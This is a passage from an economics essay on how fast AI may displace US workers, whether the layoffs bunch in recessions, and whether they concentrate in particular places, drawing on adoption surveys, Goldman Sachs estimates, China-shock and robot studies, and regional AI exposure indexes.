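If Goldman's 9% followed the same two curves, the peaks would be 0.75% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 2.5% on the fast one. The fast path would stay just under the reference capacity, and its peak would be slightly lower than the slow path's in Levy Yeyati's version. Faster adoption would still leave some extra people waiting, but far fewer than 22 million. The model is good evidence that speed can matter a lot when a shock is large compared with the economy's capacity to absorb it, but it doesn't address whether the shock from AI will be that large.

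### Earlier theories of automation that comes too fast

Before Levy Yeyati added the queue, economists had other reasons to think that automation can come too fast. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Beraja and Zorzi start from the fact that displaced workers find new work slowly and can't easily borrow in the meantime. A worker who expects to earn a good salary again in three years may want to borrow against it to pay the mortgage now, but banks usually won't allow it. Firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly.

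Lehr and Restrepo (2022) argue more generally in *Optimal Gradualism* that whenever workers take time to adjust, a change in technology or trade harms them less if it arrives gradually than all at once. They also argue that society can gain by temporarily slowing such a change.

*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024), by Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, looks at how new generations of workers replace old ones. If skills are specific to one kind of work, experienced workers can't easily move, and much of the adjustment has to come from young people choosing different careers, as it did when dial telephones replaced operators.

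A career lasts roughly forty years, so about 2.5% of the people in a typical occupation retire each year. An occupation that shrinks more slowly than that needn't lay anyone off. On Levy Yeyati's slow path, about 3% of the remaining jobs that AI can take disappear each year at the start, so retirements could cover most of the losses. By the peak, 15% of the remaining jobs disappear each year, and on the fast path 50% do. Retirements would therefore protect people only if adoption were far slower than on either path.

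The theories imply different remedies. If the problem is that people can't borrow, generous benefits or loans would help without slowing AI down. If the problem is the queue, more training places and more vacancies would help. If experienced workers can't transfer their skills, only time or direct compensation will help them much.

### How fast employers are adopting AI

The share of work hours in which people use AI is probably the best measure of adoption here, because it reflects how much people use AI as well as whether they do. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports, from a nationally representative survey of working-age adults, that generative AI assisted 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. The share of employed adults who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and workers' estimates of the time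 it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of total work hours.

These numbers are much closer to the slow path. If AI eventually assists 35% of work hours, to match the ceiling in Levy Yeyati's model, the rise from 4.1% to 6.3% implies a transition of 13 to 15 years. On the fast path, the share would have reached 13–15% by mid-2026, more than double the actual figure. Hours saved grew more slowly, which would imply a transition of 20 years or more. These estimates are crude because they fit a whole curve to two points near its beginning, and because an hour in which a lawyer uses a chatbot is not an hour of automated work.

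Surveys of firms suggest a somewhat faster pace. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of US businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The question originally covered only AI used to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%.

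Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results since then, which rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The Census Bureau then changed the wording again because of an executive order, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The next two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

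If every firm eventually uses AI, the answers to either version of the question imply that adoption will take eight or nine years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is close to the ten years Goldman assumed when it estimated a 0.6-point rise in unemployment. But a firm counts as a user if one marketing employee used AI once in two weeks, so many firms will count as adopters long before AI changes how many people they employ.

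Other surveys give very different levels, from 18% to 78%, mostly because they ask about different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. The 18% and 78% figures can both be right because 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. The large firms are also the most likely to use AI. By May 2026, 37% of them did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and Willison's chart of the Bureau's data shows 40.7% by October.

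Estimates of AI adoption still differ widely when firms are weighted by the number of people they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that firms using AI in at least one function employed 32% of workers around the end of 2025. Allen's figure for almost the same months is 78%. It comes from a survey of executives, who may know more about their firms' use of AI, or may feel pressure to say they use it. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the gaps between such surveys mostly to measurement. Trends within one survey are therefore safer to use than levels.

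None of these surveys measures displacement, and the link between adoption and job losses so far looks weak. Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey of November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their employment in the past six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and 95.7% reported no change. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

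On Levy Yeyati's slow path, 4% of the workforce loses a job in the first three years. The 0.7% fall in employment that executives expect is a net figure, so layoffs could be higher if firms also hired, but it suggests a much milder start. Executives may be poor at forecasting their own firms' layoffs, but Yotzov and colleagues report that employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the same three years.

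### Reasons to expect slow or sudden change

Limited computing capacity is one reason to expect slow adoption. Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* argues that replacing white-collar work would take orders of magnitude more computing than AI uses now. Rapid automation would raise the price of chips, data centers and electricity, which would make workers relatively cheaper and slow adoption. This seems right, but the computing needed for a given task keeps falling as models become more efficient, so the limit may loosen faster than data center construction alone would allow. Citadel Securities is also a trading firm with positions in these markets, so it is not a neutral observer.

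Another reason is that organizations change slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

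*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 80% of occupations at least one in five workers used generative AI, but in most of these occupations fewer than half did. People doing similar work used it to very different extents, so the technology is probably not the only thing that has held adoption back so far.

Others expect capable AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision, to remove many of these obstacles. In a Carnegie Endowment chart of the debate, one camp expects AI to complete many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, as investment, agents and the automation of AI research speed up progress. The other expects this to take longer, because AI still fails on unusual cases and organizations resist change. Kapoor and his coauthors say the most extreme version of the fast view, common among heads of AI companies,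 is that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. They reply that AI does far better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones.

That gap might produce sudden change in some jobs and slow change in most. Invoice processing is easy to check, and so is much of the work of payroll and claims clerks. So far, workers have mostly decided for themselves when to use AI, one task at a time. With an agent that can process invoices from start to finish, an employer can decide for a whole department at once. Regulators and professional bodies, which slow adoption in medicine and law, have much less control over accounts offices.

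The early data can't rule out such a change, because κ may not stay constant. Suppose adoption follows the slow path for five years, then switches to the fast one because agents become reliable. Employers would have displaced 8.1% of the workforce by then, an average of 1.6% a year. At the switch, the displacement rate would jump from 2.3% to 7.8% a year, and about eight months later it would reach 8.75%, the same peak as if adoption had been fast from the start. Any switch before adoption is half complete would produce the same peak. A real acceleration would be less abrupt, since firms would need time to buy and test the new systems, and the peak would be lower if total automation came to less than 35%.

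## Why automation layoffs bunch in recessions

Firms might suddenly automate faster because AI agents become reliable or because a recession forces them to cut costs. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs concluded in October 2026 that companies have mostly automated work and cut staff when the economy slowed, and he expects AI to follow the same pattern. If he is right, AI will displace few people for years and then a great many at once in a recession, when losing a job costs a worker about twice as much pay as it does in a healthy economy.

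### Why a firm would wait

Suppose new software would let an insurer run its claims department with 20 fewer clerks, saving $1 million a year, but the switch would disrupt the department and cost it three months of earnings. That loss would be $1.5 million in a good year, when the department earns $500,000 a month, but $600,000 in a slump, when it earns $200,000 a month. A manager who wants the project to pay for itself within a year will wait for the slump.

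The income that the insurer gives up is an opportunity cost. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, collect several other explanations from earlier theories. One is that managers pursue growth while sales are rising and efficiency when sales fall. Another is that a large enough drop in demand can make layoffs worthwhile despite the stigma and the loss of people who know how the firm works. A third is that some of the change comes from outdated firms closing and more modern ones replacing them. Hershbein and Kahn don't think they can tell which matters most.

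In good times a firm can also shrink a department without displacing anyone. If the insurer has 100 clerks and a fifth of them quit each year, it can cut 20 jobs a year by not replacing the clerks who leave. It can also move some clerks to a department that is growing. In a recession fewer clerks quit, because other employers are hiring less, and the insurer has few or no growing departments to move them to. It has to lay people off to make the same cut.

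Managers may also keep people for personal reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports a list of such reasons by the political writer Richard Hanania, including having people to boss around and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. Hanania argues from this list that AI will change employment less than many people expect. But the same motives could merely delay layoffs, because a manager ordered to cut costs by a tenth can't act on them for long.

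### Routine jobs since the 1980s

The main historical evidence concerns routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary, machine operator and mechanic, which are easier to automate because they follow set procedures. Briggs writes that the share of Americans in such jobs "remained stable during expansions but declined sharply during downturns". According to Lichtenberg, the share dropped in each of four recessions (the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020) and never recovered.

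Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all job losses in routine occupations occurred during downturns. They argue that total employment was slow to recover after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09, even though output rebounded, because these routine jobs didn't come back.

Other economists doubt that routine jobs are so special. Foote and Ryan, in *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that recessions since the late 1970s hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time, including the highly skilled workers whom technology favors. They also found no evidence that the long decline of middle-skill jobs caused a recent drop in the rate at which people found work, though one would expect such evidence if missing routine jobs were holding back the recovery. Middle-skill workers are also concentrated in manufacturing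 and construction, which shrink in recessions with or without new technology.

Steady automation can also produce job losses that come in steps. Suppose automation removes 1% of an occupation's jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1% in each of eight good years and removes 4% in each of two bad ones. The cycle's effects cancel out over the decade, but employment is flat in the good years and falls 5% in each bad year, even though automation never sped up. Whether automation speeds up in recessions hardly matters to the workers, because most of the layoffs come in the two bad years either way. But the steps in routine employment can't prove that recessions make firms automate faster.

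Hershbein and Kahn have better evidence on this because they compared places as well as years. They studied nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2010–15, and used each metropolitan area's earlier industry mix to estimate how hard the 2007–09 recession would hit it. A national trend affects every area, so it can't easily explain why badly hit areas changed more than others.

Between 2007 and 2010, the share of job advertisements with an education requirement rose 5.4 percentage points more in badly hit areas than in lightly hit ones, a gap equal to 16% of the 2007 average. About three-quarters of the gap remained in 2015, when unemployment had evened out. In both Detroit and Pittsburgh, for instance, about a third of advertisements had an education requirement in 2007, but by 2010 the share had risen nearly 10 points more in Detroit, which the recession hit much harder.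 Employers in badly hit areas also adopted more personal computers, which suggests they were changing how they worked.

Employers might simply have been choosier while good applicants were plentiful. Another team, using a version of the same data, concluded that this explained the whole increase in job requirements and that employers relaxed their demands as the economy improved. Hershbein and Kahn reply that this conclusion depends heavily on a brief dip in 2012. They also found that 60–70% of the increase in a typical firm's requirements between 2007 and 2010 lasted until 2015, which is hard to explain by choosiness during a slump.

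Their evidence on office work is less alarming than the history of routine jobs in general. In badly hit areas, layoffs of factory workers rose sharply, and factory employment stayed lower for years. Layoffs of clerical, administrative and sales workers rose only modestly, and employment in those jobs didn't fall relative to other areas, though this comparison would miss a decline that was the same everywhere. Employers instead asked for more skills in these jobs, and relative pay rose modestly. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, which mostly affects office work, but a clerk who did lose her job might no longer qualify for the new version of it, as Braxton and Taska found more generally.

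### Goldman's October 2026 estimates

One of Briggs's two measures of the business cycle's effect compares industries. When a new technology raises an industry's productivity by 1%, its unemployment rate normally rises temporarily by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, according to 赵's *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese-language account of the note. If national unemployment is rising at the time, the increase is 0.1 to 0.2 points bigger, which makes it between a quarter and two-thirds larger than usual.

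The other measure covers 25 occupations that technology disrupted, including photo processors, proofreaders, file clerks, travel agents and bank tellers. On average, their employment fell about 25% in the five years after the new technology arrived. It fell an extra 4% for every point that the national unemployment rate rose over those years. In a recession that raised unemployment by three points, such an occupation would therefore lose about 12% more of its jobs.

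Some of that 4% is unrelated to technology. When unemployment rises by one point, the economy loses roughly 1% of its jobs, so an ordinary occupation would shrink by about that much. The list also includes longshoremen, shipping clerks and cashiers, whose jobs depend on trade and consumer spending and would probably decline in a recession anyway. Briggs chose occupations that technology had hit especially hard, so they are closer to a worst case for AI than to a typical one.

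### Half the losses in two years

Suppose that AI displaces 9% of workers over ten years, as Goldman forecasts, and that half of them lose their jobs in a two-year recession. The displacement rate is then 4.5% ÷ 2 = 2.25% a year in the recession and 4.5% ÷ 8 = 0.56% a year in the other eight years.

| | Even pace | Each of eight quiet years | Each of two recession years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
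| Share of workforce displaced | 0.9% | 0.56% | 2.25% |
| People displaced | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 3.8 million |
| Extra unemployment, at seven months out of work each | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |

The ten-year average is 0.9% in either case. But after five quiet years, AI would have displaced 2.8% of workers instead of the 4.5% expected at an even pace, and many people would reasonably conclude that the forecast was too high.

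The 1.3-point figure is probably too low, because people take longer to find work in a recession. If they took a year, AI would add 2.25 points to an unemployment rate that was already rising. Briggs warns that AI could amplify the business cycle in this way.

Bunching also raises the average loss per displaced worker. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a laid-off worker loses 1.4 years of pay when unemployment is below 6%, and 2.8 years when it is 8% or more. If half the layoffs come in a recession that severe, the average loss is 2.1 years of pay. At a steady pace, a fifth of the layoffs would still fall in those two years, and the average would be 1.7 years. Bunching therefore adds only about a quarter to the total loss, or some 6 million years of pay. If unemployment in the recession is between 7% and 8%, bunching adds about an eighth.

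Half is an illustrative share, and there isn't enough evidence to determine the real one. If AI's productivity gains came evenly and each gain displaced a quarter to two-thirds more people in a recession than at other times, in line with Goldman's industry estimates, the two recession years would account for 24–29% of the losses. For the share to reach half, firms would also have to do more of their automating in the recession. If Jaimovich and Siu's finding on routine jobs is taken at face value, nearly all the losses would fall in the recession.

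### Would AI follow the pattern?

The historical record contains only four steps in more than forty years. One of those recessions came from a financial crisis and another from a pandemic in which governments closed workplaces, so neither is an obvious guide to the next recession.

Unlike with earlier technologies, a firm can rent AI by the month, without buying machines or rewiring an office. If switching causes little disruption, firms have less reason to wait for a slump and could lay people off in a boom. But cheap, rented AI is also easier to adopt in a slump, when a firm can't borrow to buy machines, so layoffs could bunch in recessions either less or more than before.

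The AI industry could even cause the recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI with 319,000 new data center construction jobs. For now, the new jobs outnumber the layoffs. If investors lost faith in AI and stopped funding data centers, the construction jobs would disappear just as other firms were looking to cut costs.

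The number of people displaced in a recession would depend on how much work AI could do by then. Goldman's economists think most of the productivity gains are still to come, so a recession in 2027 would probably trigger far fewer AI layoffs than one in 2032.

### What a calm 2026 can show

By November 2026, new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest on record, and employers were laying off only about 1% of their workers a month. So far, AI's effects have shown up in weak hiring. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists expect one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displaces many more people.

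These figures are strong evidence against very fast displacement. At the start of Levy Yeyati's fast path, AI would displace about 450,000 Americans a month, enough to raise layoffs by more than a quarter. Nothing like that has happened. Companies blamed AI for only about 1,200 layoffs in October, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026).

They are much weaker evidence against Goldman's forecast. In a quiet year in the illustration, AI would displace about 80,000 people a month, equal to 5% of ordinary layoffs. Total layoffs fell by more than twice that number between August and September. Counts of layoffs blamed on AI wouldn't be conclusive either, since employers needn't give the reason, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

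Few AI layoffs while the economy is growing could also mean either that they will come in a recession or that they aren't coming. The two views differ on whether firms are already keeping people whose work AI could do. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, says people do more checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of their work. If he is right, those people aren't redundant, and a recession would give firms no special reason to cut them.

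The survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives his view some support. Nine in ten executives had seen no effect of AI on productivity, so few firms can have many surplus workers because of it. That could change within a year or two as AI improves. The next recession will be a better test. Economists can then check whether jobs exposed to AI fall further than other jobs that usually shrink as much in a downturn, and whether the exposed jobs come back afterward.

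## Whether AI job losses will concentrate in particular places

A recession spreads layoffs across the whole country, so the Federal Reserve can respond by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them for just one town. If an insurer automates the claims office that is a small town's largest employer while the rest of the country is doing well, the town has to recover without much help from national policy.

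### How a local shock spreads

When the claims clerks lose their pay, they spend less in local shops and restaurants, which then cut staff. House prices fall because fewer people want to move in, and tax revenue falls too, so the town has less to spend on schools and roads. That makes the town less attractive to new businesses just when it needs them.

Economists used to expect people to leave a town that had lost many jobs until wages and employment there recovered, but many stay because they have family nearby or can't afford to move. Cheaper housing also makes staying easier, especially for people living on benefits. The places they might move to may also be losing jobs if they depend on the same industry.

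Much of this happened during the China shock. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) cites studies in which areas that competed with Chinese imports had larger falls in house prices and tax revenue, and larger increases in child poverty and in deaths linked to drugs and alcohol, than other areas.

### The China shock

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Before studying the effects, most economists expected the losses in the US to be spread thinly. They thought that if furniture factories around Hickory, North Carolina, closed, the workers would move to other industries and towns, and everyone with similar skills would earn slightly less.

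David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this in 2013 by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. For each zone they calculated

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports in that industry)

The 2013 study measured the rise in imports in dollars per worker. Later studies, including the 2021 one, measured it as a percentage of what Americans spent on the industry's products in 1991. Suppose furniture imports rose by 40 percentage points on the later measure. A zone with 10% of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 4 points from that industry, and a zone with 1% has 0.4 points. If the zones are otherwise alike, any difference in how their employment changes is probably due to the imports.

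Imports from China can also rise because Americans are buying more furniture from everyone, which would help American factories. To remove this effect, the three economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, to predict how much each American industry's imports would rise.

They found that the more exposed zones lost more manufacturing jobs, that other local employers did not make up for the losses, and that few people moved away. The 2021 study extended the results to 2019 and found that the effects persisted even though Chinese competition had leveled off around 2010. Over the whole period, this competition lowered the share of people with manufacturing jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the actual decline. For every 100 net manufacturing jobs lost, total employment fell by about 86. Only immigrants and native-born adults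 aged 25–39 left the exposed zones in noticeable numbers, and government benefits replaced little of the lost income.

Zones with fewer college graduates and a narrower range of industries fared worst. Other local shocks have also had long-lasting effects. Employment rates in coal-mining areas were still low more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

A critique published by AEI argues that many people have misunderstood this research, because it compares parts of the country with each other and does not measure the overall effect of trade with China. An exposed zone can indeed fall behind others while the whole country gains, and Autor and colleagues accept that the US probably gained a little overall. But they also calculate that a substantial share of commuting zones ended up with lower average real incomes, even after allowing generously for cheaper imported goods.

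### Places recovered more fully than workers

A commuting zone's employment rate can't show what happened to the people who used to work in its factories. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) therefore follows individual workers as well as places, using Census Bureau earnings records from 43 states for 2000–2019. The table compares a zone that was one standard deviation more exposed than average with an average zone.

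| Difference from an average zone | By 2010 | By 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing jobs, per 1,000 working-age residents in 2000 | −8 | −14 |
| Other jobs, per 1,000 | +5 | +35 |
| All jobs, per 1,000 | −3 | +21 |
| Share of working-age residents with a job | −1.4 points | −1.0 points |

By 2019 the exposed zones had more than regained their lost jobs, yet a smaller share of their residents were working. Both can be true because the population grew faster than the number of jobs. Take a zone with 10,000 working-age residents in 2000, of whom 7,460 have jobs, and leave aside any growth that all zones shared. By 2019 the zone has 211 more jobs and about 420 more working-age residents. The share with a job is then 7,671 out of 10,420, or 73.6%, a point lower than the 74.6% it started with. (The one-point gap in 2019 is uncertain enough that the true figure could be zero.)

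Most of the new jobs went to new people, many of whom were under 18 in 2000, while others were immigrants taking their first American job. They were more likely than the old factory workers to be Hispanic, female or college-educated. More than half of the job gains were in health care and education. NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025) reports that 62% of the net growth was in jobs paying in the bottom third of earnings. Factory workers who switched to other local jobs accounted for only 14% of the decline in manufacturing employment and 6% of the growth elsewhere.

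Autor and his coauthors suggest that health care grew because former factory workers stayed in the area as they aged, and their Social Security and Medicare brought in money that paid for nurses and care workers. They don't test this explanation.

The people who already had factory jobs in 2000 did less well. By 2010 their employment rate was about one percentage point lower than that of factory workers in less exposed zones. By 2019 that gap had mostly closed, to about 0.3 points, but many had left high-paying manufacturing for lower-paying local industries, and those who started in the bottom or middle third of earners had become less likely to reach the top third. They were also less likely than factory workers from less exposed zones to be working in another zone, the opposite of what economists had expected.

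Estimates by Autor and colleagues show mainly a permanent fall in job quality for the average factory worker, although they describe the effect as a permanent fall in employment. Their description fits people from low-paying factories better, since only about half of that group's lost employment had come back by 2019. All these averages include people whose factories never laid anyone off, so displaced workers lost more.

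An area average can mislead in either direction. Job counts from 2019 suggest that the exposed places had recovered, but they don't show that some workers were stuck in worse jobs. The employment rate could suggest that former factory workers were still out of work, when most of the difference came from other people. Feigenbaum and Gross faced the same problem when studying telephone operators and also solved it by tracing individuals.

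More than half of the long-run decline in manufacturing employment came from young people never taking factory jobs. A local shock therefore also harms some people who were still in school when it began, and layoff records leave them out.

### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, because they replace workers without bankrupting their employers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a method similar to the trade studies' to compare commuting zones from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure, in industrial robots per thousand workers, from its industries. They found that more exposed zones lost employment and pay relative to others, and that the losses differed by skill and between men and women.

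Automation can hurt particular places. But robots, like Chinese imports, mostly affected manufacturing, which clusters in certain towns, while office work is much more widely spread.

### Why AI losses may be spread more evenly

In June 2026, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, argued against expecting a second China shock from AI. Its *AI versus the China Shock* counts workers as highly exposed to trade if Chinese imports in their industry rose by at least 15% of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. For AI, it uses the same kind of task-exposure measure as Manning and Aguirre. The table's education figures for AI cover workers with at least half of their tasks exposed.

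| | China shock | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of workers highly exposed | about 5% | under 1% to 27%, depending on the cutoff |
| Highly exposed workers with a high school diploma or less | more than half | 17% |
| Highly exposed workers with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

In the China shock, the 40 zones ranked just below the ten most exposed had 3.2 times the average exposure, and the next 50 had 2.1 times. AI has no similar group of badly exposed zones.

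The places most exposed to AI have far more college graduates than average, while the places most exposed to Chinese imports had fewer. Educated places attract newcomers and have more business startups, so they recover faster from job losses. San Jose, for example, was heavily exposed to Chinese competition through its computer factories, but it gained so many well-paid jobs in other industries that Autor, Dorn and colleagues left it out of their analysis as an outlier.

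Educated and well-paid workers tend to cope better with losing a job, as the China shock's small effect on high earners showed. A shock spread across the country would also be easier for the Fed to offset. And if AI were displacing many people, the economy would probably be growing quickly, which would create demand for other kinds of work.

Autor himself expects AI to differ from the China shock, although he agreed in an interview with Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, that both are big changes that can happen quickly. He expects AI's effects to be much more spread out than those of Chinese competition, which hit particular towns. Gardels, in *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, quotes him on the millions of clerical jobs that have already gone: "There is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear." Autor also expects AI mostly to change tasks within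 industries, whereas Chinese competition wiped out whole industries. It also forced American firms to cut prices below what they could afford, while he expects AI to let many firms produce more with fewer inputs.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI will create another Rust Belt, but weaker reasons to expect little harm, because an evenly spread shock can still be large. EIG cites estimates that Chinese competition cost the US 1–2 million jobs, or about 1–2% of the workforce at the time. If the losses followed exposure, the ten most exposed zones lost roughly 5–10% of their jobs. If AI displaces 9% of workers, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, it would displace about as large a share of workers in the average zone as trade did in the worst-hit zones.

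That comparison overstates the harm from AI relative to trade in one respect. The 9% is a gross figure that includes many workers who would soon find other jobs, while the trade estimates are closer to a net loss. EIG concludes that comparisons with the China shock would be pointless if AI displaced many workers very quickly, but it thinks such rapid displacement is unlikely, partly because data centers take time to build.

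### The Tufts index

Other researchers expect a clear regional pattern. Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, published its American AI Jobs Risk Index in March 2026. Its paper *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026) estimates that AI could eliminate 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs within two to five years, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million. Technology centers such as San Jose, Washington and Seattle have the largest shares of jobs at risk, along with university towns such as Durham, Boulder, Ann Arbor and Madison.

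The estimates start from data on what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The researchers treat the kinds of work people most often hand over to these tools as the most automated, and assume AI already does 25% of that work. They then move every kind of work forward along the same S-shaped curve. Work that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, 10% becomes 94%, and 25% becomes 98%.

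To estimate job losses from automated tasks, they use a historical relationship that Autor and Neil Thompson estimated between employment in an occupation, the number of tasks it involves and the expertise those tasks require. They reduce the estimated losses for physical jobs, in some cases to zero. They then multiply each occupation's national loss rate by the number of people who do that job in each area. If AI eliminates 55% of programming jobs nationally, they would estimate that a city with 1,000 programmers loses 550.

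The index has several weaknesses. Its 25% starting point is an assumption. According to Digital Planet's method document, movement along the curve has no fixed conversion into years, yet the headline forecast covers two to five years. Early chatbot users are not typical workers, so programmers may look more replaceable than they are because they were quick to try the tools. The researchers also deliberately leave out new jobs, for lack of good evidence.

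Estimates that leave out new jobs probably make the big technology centers look worse than they should. The Atlanta Fed's *The Geography of AI Demand in the Southeast* (2026) reports that the region's demand for AI-related workers is concentrated in computing, engineering and business roles. That demand comes from a wide range of employers in large cities but depends on a few in smaller markets. A city such as Atlanta may therefore lose and gain many jobs at once, while a smaller place could lose its AI jobs if one company left.

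Despite its alarming headlines, the index is fairly close to EIG's view of geography. The table compares some of the index's estimates with the national average of 6.2%.

| | Share of jobs at risk | Multiple of the national average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York metro area | about 7% | 1.1 |
| San Jose metro area | 9.9% | 1.6 |
| Information industry | 18.3% | 3.0 |
| Computer programmers | 55% | 8.9 |
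| Writers and authors | 57% | 9.2 |

The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* projects that job losses will be far more concentrated by occupation than by place. San Jose has the highest share of jobs at risk of any metro area, but its risk is only 1.6 times the average, compared with 5.8 times for the ten zones most exposed to Chinese imports. By occupation, 26 of the 784 account for half of the projected losses.

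### Why maps of AI exposure disagree

Maps of AI exposure usually rely on the mix of occupations in each place. In the Tufts version, chief executives have an exposure score of 0.63, and Abilene, Texas, has 50 of them, so they contribute 31.5 to Abilene's total. Adding up the contributions from every occupation and dividing by Abilene's 63,940 workers gives an average of 0.50.

Average exposure tends to be similar everywhere, since every town has teachers, managers and shop assistants. But similar exposure can produce quite different job losses. Suppose office workers have an exposure of 0.6 and everyone else 0.3. A town where 20% of people work in offices has an average of 0.36, and one where 40% do has an average of 0.42, only 1.2 times as high. If AI then displaces a tenth of office workers and nobody else, the first town loses 2% of its jobs and the second loses 4%, twice as large a share.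 This is one reason the Tufts estimates of job loss vary more between places than EIG's exposure measure does, and EIG's 1.2 could therefore understate how concentrated displacement will be.

The maps also cover different workers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, scores metro areas by the skills that employers ask for in job advertisements. Its ranking of 386 areas, reported in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked* (Sellers, 2026), lists among the most exposed Lexington Park, Maryland, which has a naval air station that tests new military technology, and Huntsville, Alabama, a center of aerospace research. Advertisements describe the people employers want to hire, who may be quite different from the people already working there.

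Lexington Park also shows why high exposure might not lead to job losses. AI could speed up much of a Navy engineer's work, but the Navy might respond by testing more aircraft. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) checks its exposure scores against actual adoption, but adoption alone doesn't determine whether a firm will cut staff, reduce hiring or produce more.

Where the risk looks most concentrated also depends on whether places are compared by the share of jobs at risk or the total. New York has the most jobs at risk in the Tufts index, more than 600,000, mainly because it has about 9 million jobs. That total might matter to someone planning retraining programs, but the share matters more for estimating the damage to shops, house prices and schools.

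### Early evidence on AI and local jobs

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) applied the methods of the trade and robot studies to AI in 722 commuting zones. Huang estimated each zone's exposure from its industries and the share of firms in each industry that used AI, and used European adoption rates to separate AI's effects from other American trends. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment rate fell 1.25 points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th percentile, and average pay fell 3% more.

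Huang's study is some of the best evidence that AI can harm particular places, because it also controlled for robots and Chinese imports. But it examined a different kind of AI, since the survey behind it covered machine vision and self-driving factory vehicles as well as language software, and the study period ends before ChatGPT. The losses fell mostly on manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers, not on the programmers and analysts who top the Tufts list.

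Huang's national calculations also show why local losses needn't add up to a national one. If AI lets firms cut costs by 27%, one more AI-using firm in every thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points, because higher incomes create demand everywhere. With smaller savings, the effect can be negative, down to −0.2 points. These numbers can't apply to adoption today, because the share of firms using AI rose about 7 points in the year to October 2026, which would imply a rise of about 10 points in the employment rate. The calculations are still useful for showing that national employment can rise while exposed zones lose jobs relative to other places.

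AI might also harm particular places by holding down wages. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) reports that neighborhoods with high AI exposure gained skilled workers after ChatGPT's release while their wages stagnated. The researchers associate this with simpler work and more competition for jobs. The study covers only one city, and the pattern might have other causes, but a displacement rate would miss it because wages can stagnate without anyone losing a job.

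### Spread across the map, concentrated in occupations

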